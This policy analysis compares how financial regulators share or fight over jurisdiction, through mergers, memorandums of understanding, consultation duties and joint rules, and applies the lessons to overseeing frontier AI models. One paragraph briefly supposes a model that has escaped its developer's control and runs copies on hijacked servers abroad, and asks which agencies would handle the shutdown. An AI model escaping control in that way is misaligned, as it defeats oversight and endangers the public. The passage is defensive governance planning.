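Before the financial crisis of 2008, most swaps had no market regulator, because the law that lifted the ban on single-share futures had also put swaps largely outside both agencies' authority. In 2009 the SEC and CFTC agreed that the SEC would take swaps related to shares and bonds, and the CFTC those tied to interest rates, currencies, energy and metals, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, CFTC to 'harmonize' rules*. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adopted a similar division but also gave the CFTC swaps on broad share indexes, as Hamilton (2010) explains. The Act did not change the older division of futures.

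| Product | Who oversees it |
|---|---|
| An option on one company's shares | SEC |
| A future on one company's shares | Both |
| A swap on one company's shares | SEC |
| A future on a broad share index | CFTC |
| A swap on a broad share index | CFTC, with some powers for the SEC |
| A swap that combines both agencies' subjects | Both |

Dodd-Frank closed a large gap by bringing swaps under oversight, but it gave firms another boundary to deal with, between the SEC and the CFTC. A bank follows SEC rules when it buys protection against one company's default and CFTC rules when it buys protection against defaults across an index of 125 companies, though the same traders may do both on the same day. In practice, the agencies have reduced some of the differences. When the SEC began requiring reports on its swaps in 2021, it let firms file them in a way consistent with CFTC rules, under a temporary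 policy that runs until 2029.

### Why Congress has not merged them

Proposals for a merger come back every few years. GAO's *Financial Market Regulation* (1995) told Congress that a bill to combine the agencies was a logical step to consider. It listed benefits including less legal uncertainty and easier international negotiations, but left lawmakers to weigh them against the risks. The Treasury proposed a merger in 2008, but Congress ignored the proposal when it wrote Dodd-Frank. Another bill failed in 2012. During the first Trump administration, the Treasury decided that a merger "would not appreciably improve on the current system".

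The idea of merging the SEC and the CFTC returned in early 2025, when the press reported that the administration's cost-cutters were looking at it. *An SEC-CFTC Merger Would Not Save Money* (2025), by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argues that a merged agency would still need both kinds of expert, because one set of laws protects investors in companies and the other guards against cheating in markets for oil and grain. The SEC has about 5,000 staff and the CFTC about 700, and the group expects the smaller agency to become a neglected division of the larger one.

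Timothy Massad, who once chaired the CFTC, makes the best case for a merger in Brookings' *The best way to regulate digital assets*. He notes that a crypto token may resemble a share when a company issues it to raise money, and a commodity later, once nobody controls the network it runs on. Lawyers have fought over the classification in court. Tokens that counted as securities were regulated comprehensively, while others were hardly regulated at all. Massad thinks a single agency could adjust what issuers must disclose as a token changes. He also expects trading platforms to sell securities and commodity products side by side, so without a merger, one firm would need two regulators.

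Congressional committees are the main obstacle to merging the SEC and the CFTC. The banking and financial services committees oversee the SEC, the agriculture committees oversee the CFTC, and neither side wants to lose an agency. Massad would appease the agriculture committees by giving the merged agency a vice chairman for traditional commodities, whom they would confirm and oversee. That might get the bill passed, but it would also preserve some of the old division, because one senior official would answer to different members of Congress than the rest of the agency.

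A merger could still have shortened the argument over mortgage futures. The SEC and CFTC disagreed for about six years before they negotiated the accord, while the head of a merged agency could have picked one side's view in a week. But that person would have had to apply two statutes that both seemed to cover the contract. Congress would have to rewrite the statutes to fix that, which it can do with or without a merger.

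### Closer cooperation in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the two agencies issued a joint statement and announced a roundtable on harmonising their rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC and CFTC Call for Regulatory Harmonization Opportunities* (2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that this was not a step towards a merger, which would be up to Congress and the President. At the roundtable Lukken pointed out that the agencies had signed five memorandums of understanding (MOUs), or written agreements to cooperate, in 25 years, including one he had signed himself. He said that all were well-intentioned but had not been enough.

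In January 2026 the SEC and CFTC turned Project Crypto, an SEC programme to modernise the rules for digital assets, into a joint effort, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC and CFTC Announce Joint “Project Crypto” Initiative* (2026) reports. By March they were discussing a move into the same building complex. Atkins told a futures conference that month that a firm registered with both agencies faces two sets of examinations and two reporting systems even where the risks are much the same. In the speech, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Fostering Regulatory Harmony Between SEC and CFTC* (2026) reproduces, he proposed that each agency accept compliance with the other's rules where the results are comparable. Staff from both agencies would also meet jointly with firms whose new products fell near the boundary between their jurisdictions.

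In a new agreement dated 11 March, the SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the agencies say they will try to plan examinations together, tell each other in advance about decisions that affect both, and identify possible overlaps at the start of an investigation. But the agreement does not change either agency's jurisdiction or create any legal duties. Each agency decides whether to share any piece of information, and either can leave on 30 days' notice.

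That month the agencies also published a joint classification of crypto tokens, showing which kinds each would oversee. Lee Reiners of Duke University told Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Cops Team Up for Crypto Clarity After Shedding Staff* that the moves pointed towards a "de facto merger". He has a point about how the staff work, but the underlying law has not changed. A bill to regulate everyday trading in crypto passed the House in 2025 and then stalled, after which the CFTC turned to a provision of Dodd-Frank to give itself a form of authority, according to Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*. Atkins also left open whether some event contracts, which pay out if a specified event occurs, fall under the SEC's authority. Cooperation has gone unusually far under two chairmen who want it, but their successors could undo much of it.

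### Banks that chose their supervisor

The SEC and CFTC fought over products that both wanted to regulate. American banks posed a different problem because they could choose their supervisor through their choice of charter, the licence under which a bank operates. Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised banks with national charters, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks with federal charters. A bank with a state charter answered to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Banks could change charters, and the OCC and OTS relied on fees from the banks they supervised, so either agency could lose part of its budget if it annoyed a large bank.

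Countrywide, the biggest American mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and became a savings bank under the OTS. Critics have since said that it was looking for a lenient supervisor. Within a year it was in such trouble that Bank of America agreed to buy it. The change of charter can't have caused most of its losses, because Countrywide had made many of its worst loans under its earlier supervisors. But it does show how easily a large lender could switch supervisors.

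The OTS also supervised the insurance group AIG as a whole, because AIG owned a small savings bank, while state insurance departments oversaw its insurers. But the danger was in a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had sold a huge volume of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. The OTS had authority over the parent company but lacked the expertise to judge what the subsidiary was doing. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing, and the following year the acting head of the OTS acknowledged to Congress that his office shared responsibility.

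Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS. In 2011 the OCC took over supervision of federal savings banks, and the Federal Reserve took over supervision of the companies that owned them. The merger helped, because a lender unhappy with the OCC could no longer switch to the OTS. Banks can still choose between a national and a state charter, though the law now makes it hard for a bank under a serious enforcement order to switch. Abolishing the OTS also did not by itself give regulators the expertise to understand credit default swaps.

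### Britain's single regulator

Britain went much further, combining its supervisors of banks, insurers and investment firms into the Financial Services Authority (FSA) from 1997. The FSA took over banking supervision from the Bank of England in 1998 and gained its full powers in 2001. A group that sold mortgages, insurance and shares then had one regulator, so there was no obvious reason for disputes like those between the SEC and CFTC over which agency should regulate a product.

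The Bank of England kept the power to lend to a bank in an emergency, and the Treasury kept control of public money. A memorandum of understanding set out what each of them and the merged regulator would do in a crisis.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), Bank of England and Treasury had to work together in 2007 to handle a crisis at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that financed itself largely by borrowing in the money markets, which froze that August. The FSA knew the bank as its supervisor. The Bank of England could lend to it but worried that rescuing one reckless lender would encourage others, and only the Treasury could guarantee deposits. On 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support. Customers queued the next morning to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century. The Treasury did not guarantee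 their deposits until 17 September.

A parliamentary committee later criticised the arrangement because nobody was clearly in charge. It criticised the FSA's supervision of Northern Rock at least as harshly, and the FSA admitted in its own review that it had assigned too few people to the bank and had not checked their work properly. Those failures occurred within one agency, on a subject that was clearly its responsibility. The merger had removed the boundaries between banking, insurance and securities, but it had also put bank supervision and emergency lending in separate agencies, where the boundary between them mattered more.

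In April 2013 Britain split the FSA in two. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers can survive losses, and the Financial Conduct Authority checks how firms treat customers and behave in markets. So the people who supervise a bank's finances now work for the institution that may have to lend to it. But a bank again has two regulators, whose aims can conflict. If the conduct regulator orders a weak bank to compensate millions of customers, it may push the bank towards failure. Parliament therefore required the two to coordinate and let the prudential regulator stop the conduct regulator from taking certain actions that would threaten financial stability.

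### A council over separate agencies

The United States chose a third design after the crisis. Dodd-Frank kept nearly all the agencies and put a committee over them, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the CFTC and the main banking agencies. The council is meant to look for dangers to the whole financial system that no single member would notice or be responsible for, as had happened with AIG.

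The council's strongest power is designation, which places a large financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. The council can also recommend that an agency tighten its rules, and the agency must then either act or explain in writing why not. If two member agencies disagree about which of them has jurisdiction, the council can recommend an answer, but the law doesn't require them to follow it. The council also can't write most rules itself.

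In 2013 and 2014 the council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost. The council released the other three by October 2018. GE Capital had sold much of its business before its release, arguably making itself safer in order to escape designation, which is a partial success. But by the end of 2018, no company was subject to the council's strongest power.

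The council's softer powers have had some effect. In 2012 the SEC's chair could not get enough votes on her commission to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council proposed recommendations that would have forced the SEC to respond in public, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014. The reforms did not prevent another run on some of these funds in March 2020. In 2016 GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the council's powers matched its mission. They probably don't, since the council is responsible for addressing threats to the whole system but depends on its members for almost all of the action.

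### Fewer agencies, less overlap, more coordination

Britain and the United States each changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) offers a way to separate the changes by distinguishing how centralised authority is, how far agencies' authority overlaps, and how much the agencies coordinate. A reform can change any of these without changing the others.

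The main example is President Obama's 2012 proposal to combine six business and trade agencies into one department. The White House complained that the agencies' duties overlapped and that small firms struggled to deal with them. But the new department would have had four divisions whose subjects still seemed to overlap, since both the small business division and the statistics division might collect figures on small firms. Giving each agency a distinct task would have reduced the duplication without a merger, and a duty to coordinate could have helped the firms.

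Abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision removed one of several competing supervisors. The Shad-Johnson accord reduced overlap between agencies that stayed separate, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council added coordination between agencies without changing their jurisdictions. Britain's Financial Services Authority brought much of financial regulation into one agency but still coordinated badly with the Bank of England.

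### Which boundaries a frontier regulator would keep

For frontier models, a merger would help most where several offices want to make the same decision. Rival bills have favoured the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. If all three had a say over dangerous models, they could easily repeat the quarrel over mortgage futures, and a developer could wait years to learn whose approval it needed. One agency head could decide such a case quickly. A merger would also stop developers from playing one office off against another.

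Merging agencies would not stop AI developers from finding a lenient examiner if the law let them choose and pay a private auditor, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. The auditor would depend on fees from the company it examined, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did with Countrywide. The regulator could guard against this by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees, so that a strict auditor would not lose the client.

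A merged agency's jurisdiction would still have a boundary. Congress would have to define a frontier model, and developers would build models just below the definition or alter them until they crossed it, much as share indexes move between the jurisdictions of the SEC and the CFTC. Bank supervisors would still oversee banks' AI agents, and the FDA would still oversee medical products, unless the new agency took over those duties too. A merger that large would put people who test for hacking and people who inspect pacemakers under one head, who would still have to coordinate their work.

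Northern Rock is the most worrying comparison, because the single regulator knew the firm but needed other agencies to act. An AI regulator could order a developer to shut down a model that had escaped its control. But if copies were running on hijacked servers in three countries, the regulator would need a cybersecurity agency to warn the owners, police to seize machines and diplomats to call foreign governments, probably within hours. Congress could prepare by naming who leads the response and whose decision prevails if the agencies disagree, as Parliament did for its two financial regulators. It would have to make those rules binding, which it did not do for the Financial Stability Oversight Council.

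## Whether agreements and duties to consult make agencies cooperate

Governments usually keep agencies that share a problem separate, so they need ways other than a merger to get them to work together. Officials may phone each other, their agencies may sign an agreement, or a statute may require them to cooperate. Stronger tools make it harder for a reluctant agency to ignore another, but they generally take more time and staff.

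### Tools from weak to strong

Much coordination is informal. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several departments who had met over lunch for 25 years to exchange information about shared problems. The meetings cost almost nothing, but no one could have required the officials to attend.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) puts such cooperation in writing. A consultation duty goes further, because a statute requires one agency to ask another for its views before acting. Congress can strengthen that duty in small steps. Before the EPA issues certain pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for their opinions. If they reply in writing within 30 days, the EPA must publish their comments and its response. The federal energy regulator has less freedom when it licenses a hydropower dam. It must ask interested federal agencies for recommendations,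 and it can reject a recommendation only if it finds that following it would conflict with the law and publicly explains why.

Under the strictest arrangements, one agency needs another's agreement before it can act. The Interior Secretary, for example, cannot issue rules on coal mining waste unless the EPA concurs.

| Tool | What an agency has to do | Who can enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
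| Informal contact | Nothing | Nobody | Contacts disappear when people change jobs |
| MOU | Whatever it promised | The agencies' own heads and political superiors | Negotiation, then regular updating |
| Consultation duty | Ask before acting | Usually courts, if somebody sues | Delay, and staff time at both agencies |
| Duty to answer publicly | Publish the advice and a reply | Courts, which can examine the reasons | A longer written record |
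| Joint rulemaking | Agree on one text | Courts can enforce the rule, but seldom the partnership | Long negotiations |
| Concurrence or veto | Get approval, or avoid a veto | The other agency, and courts | Deadlock |

Freeman and Rossi conclude that coordination will often bring substantial benefits. It can save firms and agencies money and bring more expertise into a decision, while keeping some of the competition between agencies that a merger would end. They also think a coordination tool is more likely to work if it serves the purpose for which Congress divided the authority, and that agencies may need the White House to push them to coordinate. Freeman worked at the White House on some of the policies the article covers, so she knew them well but was hardly a neutral judge of them. She and Rossi argue mainly from cases and do not measure how often each tool succeeds.

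ACUS based its 2012 recommendation on a report by the same two scholars. ACUS advised agencies with related duties to write down how they would settle disputes over jurisdiction and avoid repeating each other's work. It also advised them to consult early, before their positions were fixed, and said an agency with a duty to consult should help pay for joint technical teams where it can. The recommendation cites a GAO finding that seven of nine financial regulators had no written policies for coordinating their rules. ACUS also asked for an assessment of what consultations, agreements and joint rules cost and achieve, which suggests that nobody had good figures.

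### What an MOU contains

An agreement's scope clause states what the agreement covers and what each agency does. Under a 1954 agreement, the FDA or the FTC, but not both, takes action against a company over prescription drug advertising, unless the public interest requires otherwise. A narrow clause like this is easy to follow, but it is little help with a product the agencies did not foresee.

A handover clause sets when responsibility passes from one agency to the other, such as at the harvest of cell-cultured meat. When several agencies must approve the same project, the agreement can name a lead agency instead. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land, and the following year the department signed an MOU with eight other agencies. The MOU had little effect, because applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. A new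 agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that managed the land, set timelines and required a single record for all the reviews. Freeman and Rossi see this as a sign of how hard coordination can be even when Congress orders it.

The information clause sets out what the agencies share and how. A 2005 agreement lets the federal energy regulator request data on futures and options from the CFTC and specifies who it may pass the data to. Sharing on request works only if an agency knows what to ask for. In the egg case, the FDA would have had to guess that an Agriculture Department laboratory had a positive test, so a duty to volunteer warnings would have been more useful.

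Confidentiality clauses limit that sharing. Some of the limits come from statute, so an agreement cannot remove them. The Trade Secrets Act, for instance, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. The 2026 agreement between the SEC and CFTC goes further than the law requires and lets each agency withhold anything.

A disputes clause should say which disputes go to senior officials and who makes the final decision. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers have such a process for disputes over permits to fill wetlands and other waters. According to an EPA fact sheet, the EPA can use it for an individual permit only if the dispute concerns an "aquatic resource of national importance". This threshold keeps minor disputes from reaching senior officials.

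ACUS recommended that agreements include expiry dates and measures of progress, so that agencies would regularly have to ask whether each agreement was still worth having.

Courts can't enforce most memoranda of understanding (MOUs) because the agencies didn't intend them to be legally binding. The US Geological Survey's policy, for example, defines an MOU as a written agreement that is not legally binding or enforceable. Agencies often add that the agreement gives nobody else any rights, so a company or a consumer can't sue when an agency breaks it. Departments that answer to the President are also supposed to settle disputes with each other within the executive branch. Exceptions are rare, but in 2006 a federal court in Colorado was willing to review a commitment about water that an agency had made in an MOU.

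Making every MOU enforceable would probably backfire, because agencies' lawyers would then advise them to promise less.

### Why agreements lapse

GAO has repeatedly found agreements that were out of date because the agencies that signed them had changed. In 2006 the General Services Administration (the government's landlord) and the Federal Protective Service agreed how to divide the work of protecting federal buildings. According to FMLink's *GAO urges GSA, DHS to strengthen collaboration to protect federal facilities*, later reorganisations and policy changes made parts of the agreement inaccurate. The two agencies reopened negotiations in August 2015 but set no date for finishing them.

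The FDA's 2018 agreement with the federal cybersecurity agency on medical devices became outdated even sooner. Five years later, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that GAO wanted the agencies to update it to reflect changes in their organisation and procedures, and both agreed. An AI agreement would probably become outdated faster, since the products change as well as the agencies.

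Agencies sometimes fail to keep track of their agreements. GAO found that the federal personnel office had not identified or monitored expired agreements on connecting its computer systems with those of seven agencies, according to Government Executive's *OPM’s talent acquisition system needs better processes for managing agencies’ data* (2024). An expiry date is useless unless an official is responsible for tracking it. In other cases agencies don't know whether an agreement works. GAO told the defence and veterans' departments to set goals for their agreements on sharing health care resources and to collect data on the results.

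GAO's remedies are mostly about maintaining agreements and keeping records. In its guide to collaboration, GAO asks whether agencies have a way to monitor and update the agreements they sign. In its 2026 advice on agreements with tribes, it adds that officials should record important decisions so that their successors understand them. These steps would help agencies that want to cooperate but forget to. However, an agency that has lost interest in cooperating can update its agreement every year and still not talk to the other agencies.

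### A veto that the EPA rarely uses

Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to put dredged or fill material, such as soil or mining waste, into rivers and wetlands. The EPA can prohibit the use of a site if the material would do unacceptable damage to water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation. In *Vetoing Wetland Permits Under Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act*, Blumm and Mering call this power of one federal agency over another "quite unusual and perhaps unprecedented in environmental law".

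The EPA had used its veto 14 times by January 2023, according to *EPA's Veto Authority* (2016), a fact sheet since updated. The Corps authorises about 74,000 activities a year. If that average has held since 1972, the EPA vetoed roughly one in 260,000. Eleven of the vetoes date from 1981 to 1990. They stopped projects as different as a shopping mall in Massachusetts and a large dam in Colorado. Thirteen of the 14 vetoes took six to twenty months from the first formal step. The other, against a mine in Alaska, took about nine years.

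The ratio makes the veto look weaker than it is. A Corps official who knows that the EPA could object may ask the applicant for changes first, and the count doesn't include those cases. But many of the 74,000 activities go ahead under general permits, which cover a category of work without a review of each project. Gerrish (2023) argues in *The Case for Vetoing General Permits under Section 404(c)* that the growth of these permits has upset the balance between the two agencies. The EPA can't easily object to a project that nobody has reviewed individually. A regulator that approved AI models by category would create the same problem for any agency with a veto.

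The veto also depends on who runs the EPA. The agency proposed limits on the Pebble copper and gold mine in Alaska in 2014, withdrew them in 2019 and blocked the mine in 2023. But the Trump administration defended the 2023 decision in court, as Willson reported in June (*Trump defends Biden's Alaska mine veto in court*, 2026), and a federal judge upheld it on 1 December (Brooks, *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska*, 2026). The court rejected nearly all of the challengers' arguments, according to *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (Trustees for Alaska, 2026), a statement by lawyers for groups that had joined the case on the EPA's side.

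Companies worry most about a late veto, because the EPA can act even after the Corps has issued a permit. In 2011, it vetoed a West Virginia coal mine's permit almost four years after the Corps granted it. Guillén (2026), in *Energy groups ask Trump to limit EPA’s veto authority*, reports that an industry coalition fears a future president will use the EPA's veto against fossil fuel projects that now have permits. An AI developer would have the same worry if a second agency could withdraw a model's approval at any time. But a strict deadline for withdrawing approval would also be risky, since testers may discover a dangerous capability only after release.

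### Consulting on endangered species

The Endangered Species Act imposes one of the strongest consultation duties in American law. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits something that may affect a listed species, it must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. Many cases end informally, once the service agrees that harm is unlikely. Otherwise the service writes a formal opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival or damage its critical habitat. If so, the service must suggest alternatives where it can.

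The duty is formally procedural, but Freeman and Rossi note that it can work like a veto. An agency that ignores the opinion risks penalties, and a court may find the agency's decision arbitrary.

Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined how the Fish and Wildlife Service uses this power. They analysed all 88,290 consultations that it had recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Li (2017), in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*, gave Congress the main results:

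| Finding | Informal consultations | Formal consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Median length | 13 days | 62 days |
| Findings of jeopardy | Not applicable | 2 |
| Projects stopped by such a finding | 0 | 0 |

One of the two findings concerned fire retardant in national forests, and the other concerned a water project that threatened the delta smelt, a small fish. Both projects went ahead after changes or with conditions. About a fifth of the formal consultations took longer than the 135 days the regulations normally allow, though many of those had agreed extensions.

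Malcom and Li, who worked for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, concluded that the figures rebut many complaints about the law's burden. *Widely Divergent Views of Section 7 Consultation Described in PNAS Articles*, by the law firm Nossaman, whose attorneys had published a response, accepts the figures but not the conclusion. A short consultation can still force a company to make expensive changes. The service also decides when a formal consultation begins, so months of earlier discussion may not count. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, adds that applicants may redesign projects in advance to avoid trouble. These objections are fair because the database has no data on costs.

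The same figures could mean that the service is too lenient. A study of 73,560 consultations from 1987 to 1991 counted 350 jeopardy findings and 18 blocked projects. Excluding two consultations that accounted for 63% of those findings still leaves about 130, compared with two in the later period. In HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*, Li suggested that agencies had learned to design less harmful projects, the service had become less strict, or everyone had become better at negotiating. He thought all three had probably played a part. In his testimony, he worried that budget cuts and political pressure might be leading the service to approve projects that needed more changes. The data can't show which explanation matters most because they don't record what happened to the animals.

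A later study, *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019), comes closer to showing what consultation adds. It compared agencies' predictions of their projects' effects with the National Marine Fisheries Service's conclusions in 24,893 consultations from 2000 to 2017. The two agreed 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the agency proposing the project had underestimated the harm in 71% of cases. The EPA was among the agencies that tended to underestimate harm, so its environmental mission did not make up for its lack of knowledge about fish.

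In 22 consultations, fewer than one in a thousand, an agency thought its project would do no harm but the service found that it would jeopardise a species. The duty to consult exists to catch these cases. Evans and colleagues assume that the service was right whenever the two disagreed, which is reasonable on average but probably not always true. The law also lets an agency skip consultation if it decides by itself that a project will have no effect at all, a weakness that their data can't measure.

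In AI oversight, the agency making a decision shouldn't be the only one to judge whether another agency needs to hear about it. A central body might see no reason to tell bank supervisors about a change to how a model reads long documents, even though the change could cause a bank's AI agent to misread payment instructions.

### Joint rules on car emissions

The best-known American example of joint rulemaking arose because the EPA's limits on greenhouse gases from cars overlapped with the highway safety agency's fuel economy standards. A car emits carbon dioxide roughly in proportion to the fuel it burns, so both agencies were regulating much the same thing.

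In April 2010 the two agencies issued a joint rule for model years 2012 to 2016, which let carmakers design one national fleet. California, which had wanted stricter standards of its own, agreed to accept compliance with the federal ones. ACUS notes that a White House energy office received credit for bringing the agencies together. It also helped that the government had just rescued two of the largest carmakers and that the industry badly wanted to avoid separate state rules. A second joint rule followed in 2012 and was meant to run to 2025, although by statute the highway safety agency could set final standards for only five years at a time.

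The partnership broke down as administrations changed. In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the EPA confirmed its later standards without waiting for the highway safety agency. The Trump administration reversed that decision, and in 2020 the two agencies issued another joint rule, which weakened the standards. The EPA's inspector general found that the highway safety agency had done the main analysis and that the EPA's technical staff had played little part. Under President Biden the agencies went back to writing separate rules. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, so there were no longer two sets of standards to align.

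Courts could enforce each of these standards against carmakers while it was in force. But unless a statute requires it, agencies that issue a joint rule do not have to keep sharing their analysis or write the next rule together. The 2020 rule shows that two agencies can sign the same text after one has done most of the analysis. If a frontier-model body and a bank supervisor issued a joint standard for AI agents, Congress might want each to publish its own technical findings.

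Joint rules are uncommon. Freeman and Rossi counted 139 in 2010, or 3.9% of all federal rules.

### What courts can add

Judges may also influence whether agencies cooperate. Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* gives the abstract of a 2013 article by the law professor Catherine Sharkey. The article starts from a problem with *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts at the time generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Some courts refused to defer when several agencies enforced the same statute.

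Sharkey describes two ways for agencies that share a subject to regain deference from the courts. The agencies could divide the subject so that each regained deference in its own area, or a court could ask the other agencies for their views and defer more readily if they agreed. The second approach would reward agencies for working out a common position.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, which removed most of that reward. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. A court could still ask a bank supervisor for its view of an AI regulator's interpretation, and might give some weight to agreement between them. Even before 2024, Freeman and Rossi doubted that courts would defer just because several agencies agreed. They expected judges to give more credit to coordination that had improved the analysis. In any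 case, a court can help only after somebody has sued, which is too late if a model is already taking money from bank accounts.

### Why agencies make rules together without an order

Agencies from different departments issued almost 3,000 rules together between 1997 and 2016, and most joint policymaking appears to be voluntary. Officials say they learn from the other agency's expertise, but that the process is slow. A joint working group drafts the rule, sends it up through both agencies and meets again to deal with the changes, repeating these steps until everyone is satisfied.

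One explanation for why agencies go to the trouble of writing joint rules is political. If the President is likely to oppose a rule, two agencies that agree may look more convincing than one, and they can share the blame if the White House objects anyway. Data on 32 agencies from 1997 to 2012 fit this explanation. When both agencies in a pair were ideologically distant from the President, a typical increase in how close they were to each other raised the chance of a joint rule from about 25% to 33%, but it did not raise the chance when both were close to the President.

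The White House office that reviews rules also asked for changes to joint rules less often than to other rules, by about 13.5 percentage points. That could mean the office trusted joint rules more, or that agencies chose less controversial subjects for joint work. The data don't reliably show which joint rules Congress had required, or whether joint rules were better than others.

If the explanation is right, voluntary cooperation depends on conditions that have little to do with how serious the danger is. A frontier-model body and a bank supervisor that both had the President's support might see no need to write joint rules, even if banks badly needed such rules. Agencies with very different outlooks would find it even harder to agree, though they might have the most to learn from each other.

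### Terms for a frontier-model body and a bank supervisor

An agreement between a central body for frontier models and a bank supervisor could start with the case of a bank's AI agent whose underlying model has a flaw. The deadlines below are illustrative, and a joint exercise would soon show whether they were realistic.

1. **Scope.** The agreement covers any frontier model that a supervised bank uses, including one inside a product from another company. Fair lending and the bank's finances stay with the supervisor.
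2. **Handover.** The supervisor acts first, for example by making the bank cap its agent's payments. It refers the case to the central body when the fault appears at a second bank or when only the developer can repair it. The central body confirms in writing that it has taken the case, and tells the supervisor how it ends.
3. **Warnings.** Each agency tells the other within 24 hours about a fault that could spread to other banks, without waiting for a request. The central body also passes on advance notice when a developer plans to change or retire a model that banks rely on.
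4. **Confidentiality.** Named officials on each side can see test results and bank examination records. Instructions that would help an attacker stay with the central body, which tells the supervisor what banks need to do to protect themselves.
5. **Consultation.** The central body asks for the supervisor's advice before it orders a developer to withdraw a model that banks use. It must explain in writing if it rejects the advice. In an emergency it can act first and consult afterwards. The supervisor can start a consultation itself.
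6. **Disputes.** Staff have two days to settle a disagreement and the agency heads have three more, after which a named official decides. Meanwhile, each agency can still use its own powers to prevent harm.
7. **Staff and review.** Each agency pays for a liaison officer and a deputy. They publish how many warnings arrived on time. The agreement ends after two years unless both agencies renew it, and a reorganisation at either one triggers an earlier review.

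The supervisor would not get a veto over a model's release. Its expertise is in banking, and it can already restrict what banks do with a model. A veto would also let it withhold the model from hospitals and software firms.

The two agencies could sign most of this without new legislation, but a later agency head could drop the duties to warn and to answer advice unless a statute made them binding. Congress might also have to authorise the exchange of trade secrets and examination records. The disputes clause is the hardest to write. The leading proposals would put the frontier regulator in the Commerce Department, while the Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, has considerable independence from the President. A White House official could settle a dispute between two cabinet departments, but bank supervisors would resist giving that official the final decision over them.

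## Which agencies can test a frontier model

A central body can warn a bank supervisor about a model only if someone in government can test it. Few people can, and AI developers employ most of them. The government could respond by gathering its testers in a single office, but testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent takes chemists as well as AI specialists, and many of those chemists already work for other agencies. People also disagree about whether the office that tests a model should decide what happens next. The supervisor Wills proposes would do both, while Britain's AISI tests models and leaves any decision to others.

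### Money and staff

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is this year's half of a loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of AISI's, but it counts only the appropriation. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who have tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, its parent department at the time.

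The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the work the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, which includes standards and monitoring as well as testing. Representative Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Yet his bill would authorise only $20 million because a House rule capped the amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

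The EU AI Office's safety team has about 40 people, fewer than AISI's. Sectoral regulators seldom publish comparable figures. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* found little public information about which Treasury offices would work on AI security or what capacity they had. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, should be one of the stronger candidates to test frontier models, but the Brennan Center notes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third.

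These are small sums for a government. The SEC alone spends about $2 billion a year, so Congress could afford several offices the size of AISI. The argument for a single office therefore depends on the shortage of people. Transformer offers some evidence that a bigger team finds more weaknesses. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found others that nobody published, so the comparison is rough.

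A single office can also lose its capacity quickly. CAISI has had no permanent director since the summer. In Britain, a new government broke up DSIT in July. A member of the House of Lords warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly. If every regulator depended on one office for tests, a disruption there would affect all of them.

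### Who tests and who decides

The SAFE AI Act draft would make the Commerce Department responsible for both testing and decision-making. That would encourage developers to cooperate with the testers, but officials who do both may be tempted to play down a result that makes their earlier decision look bad.

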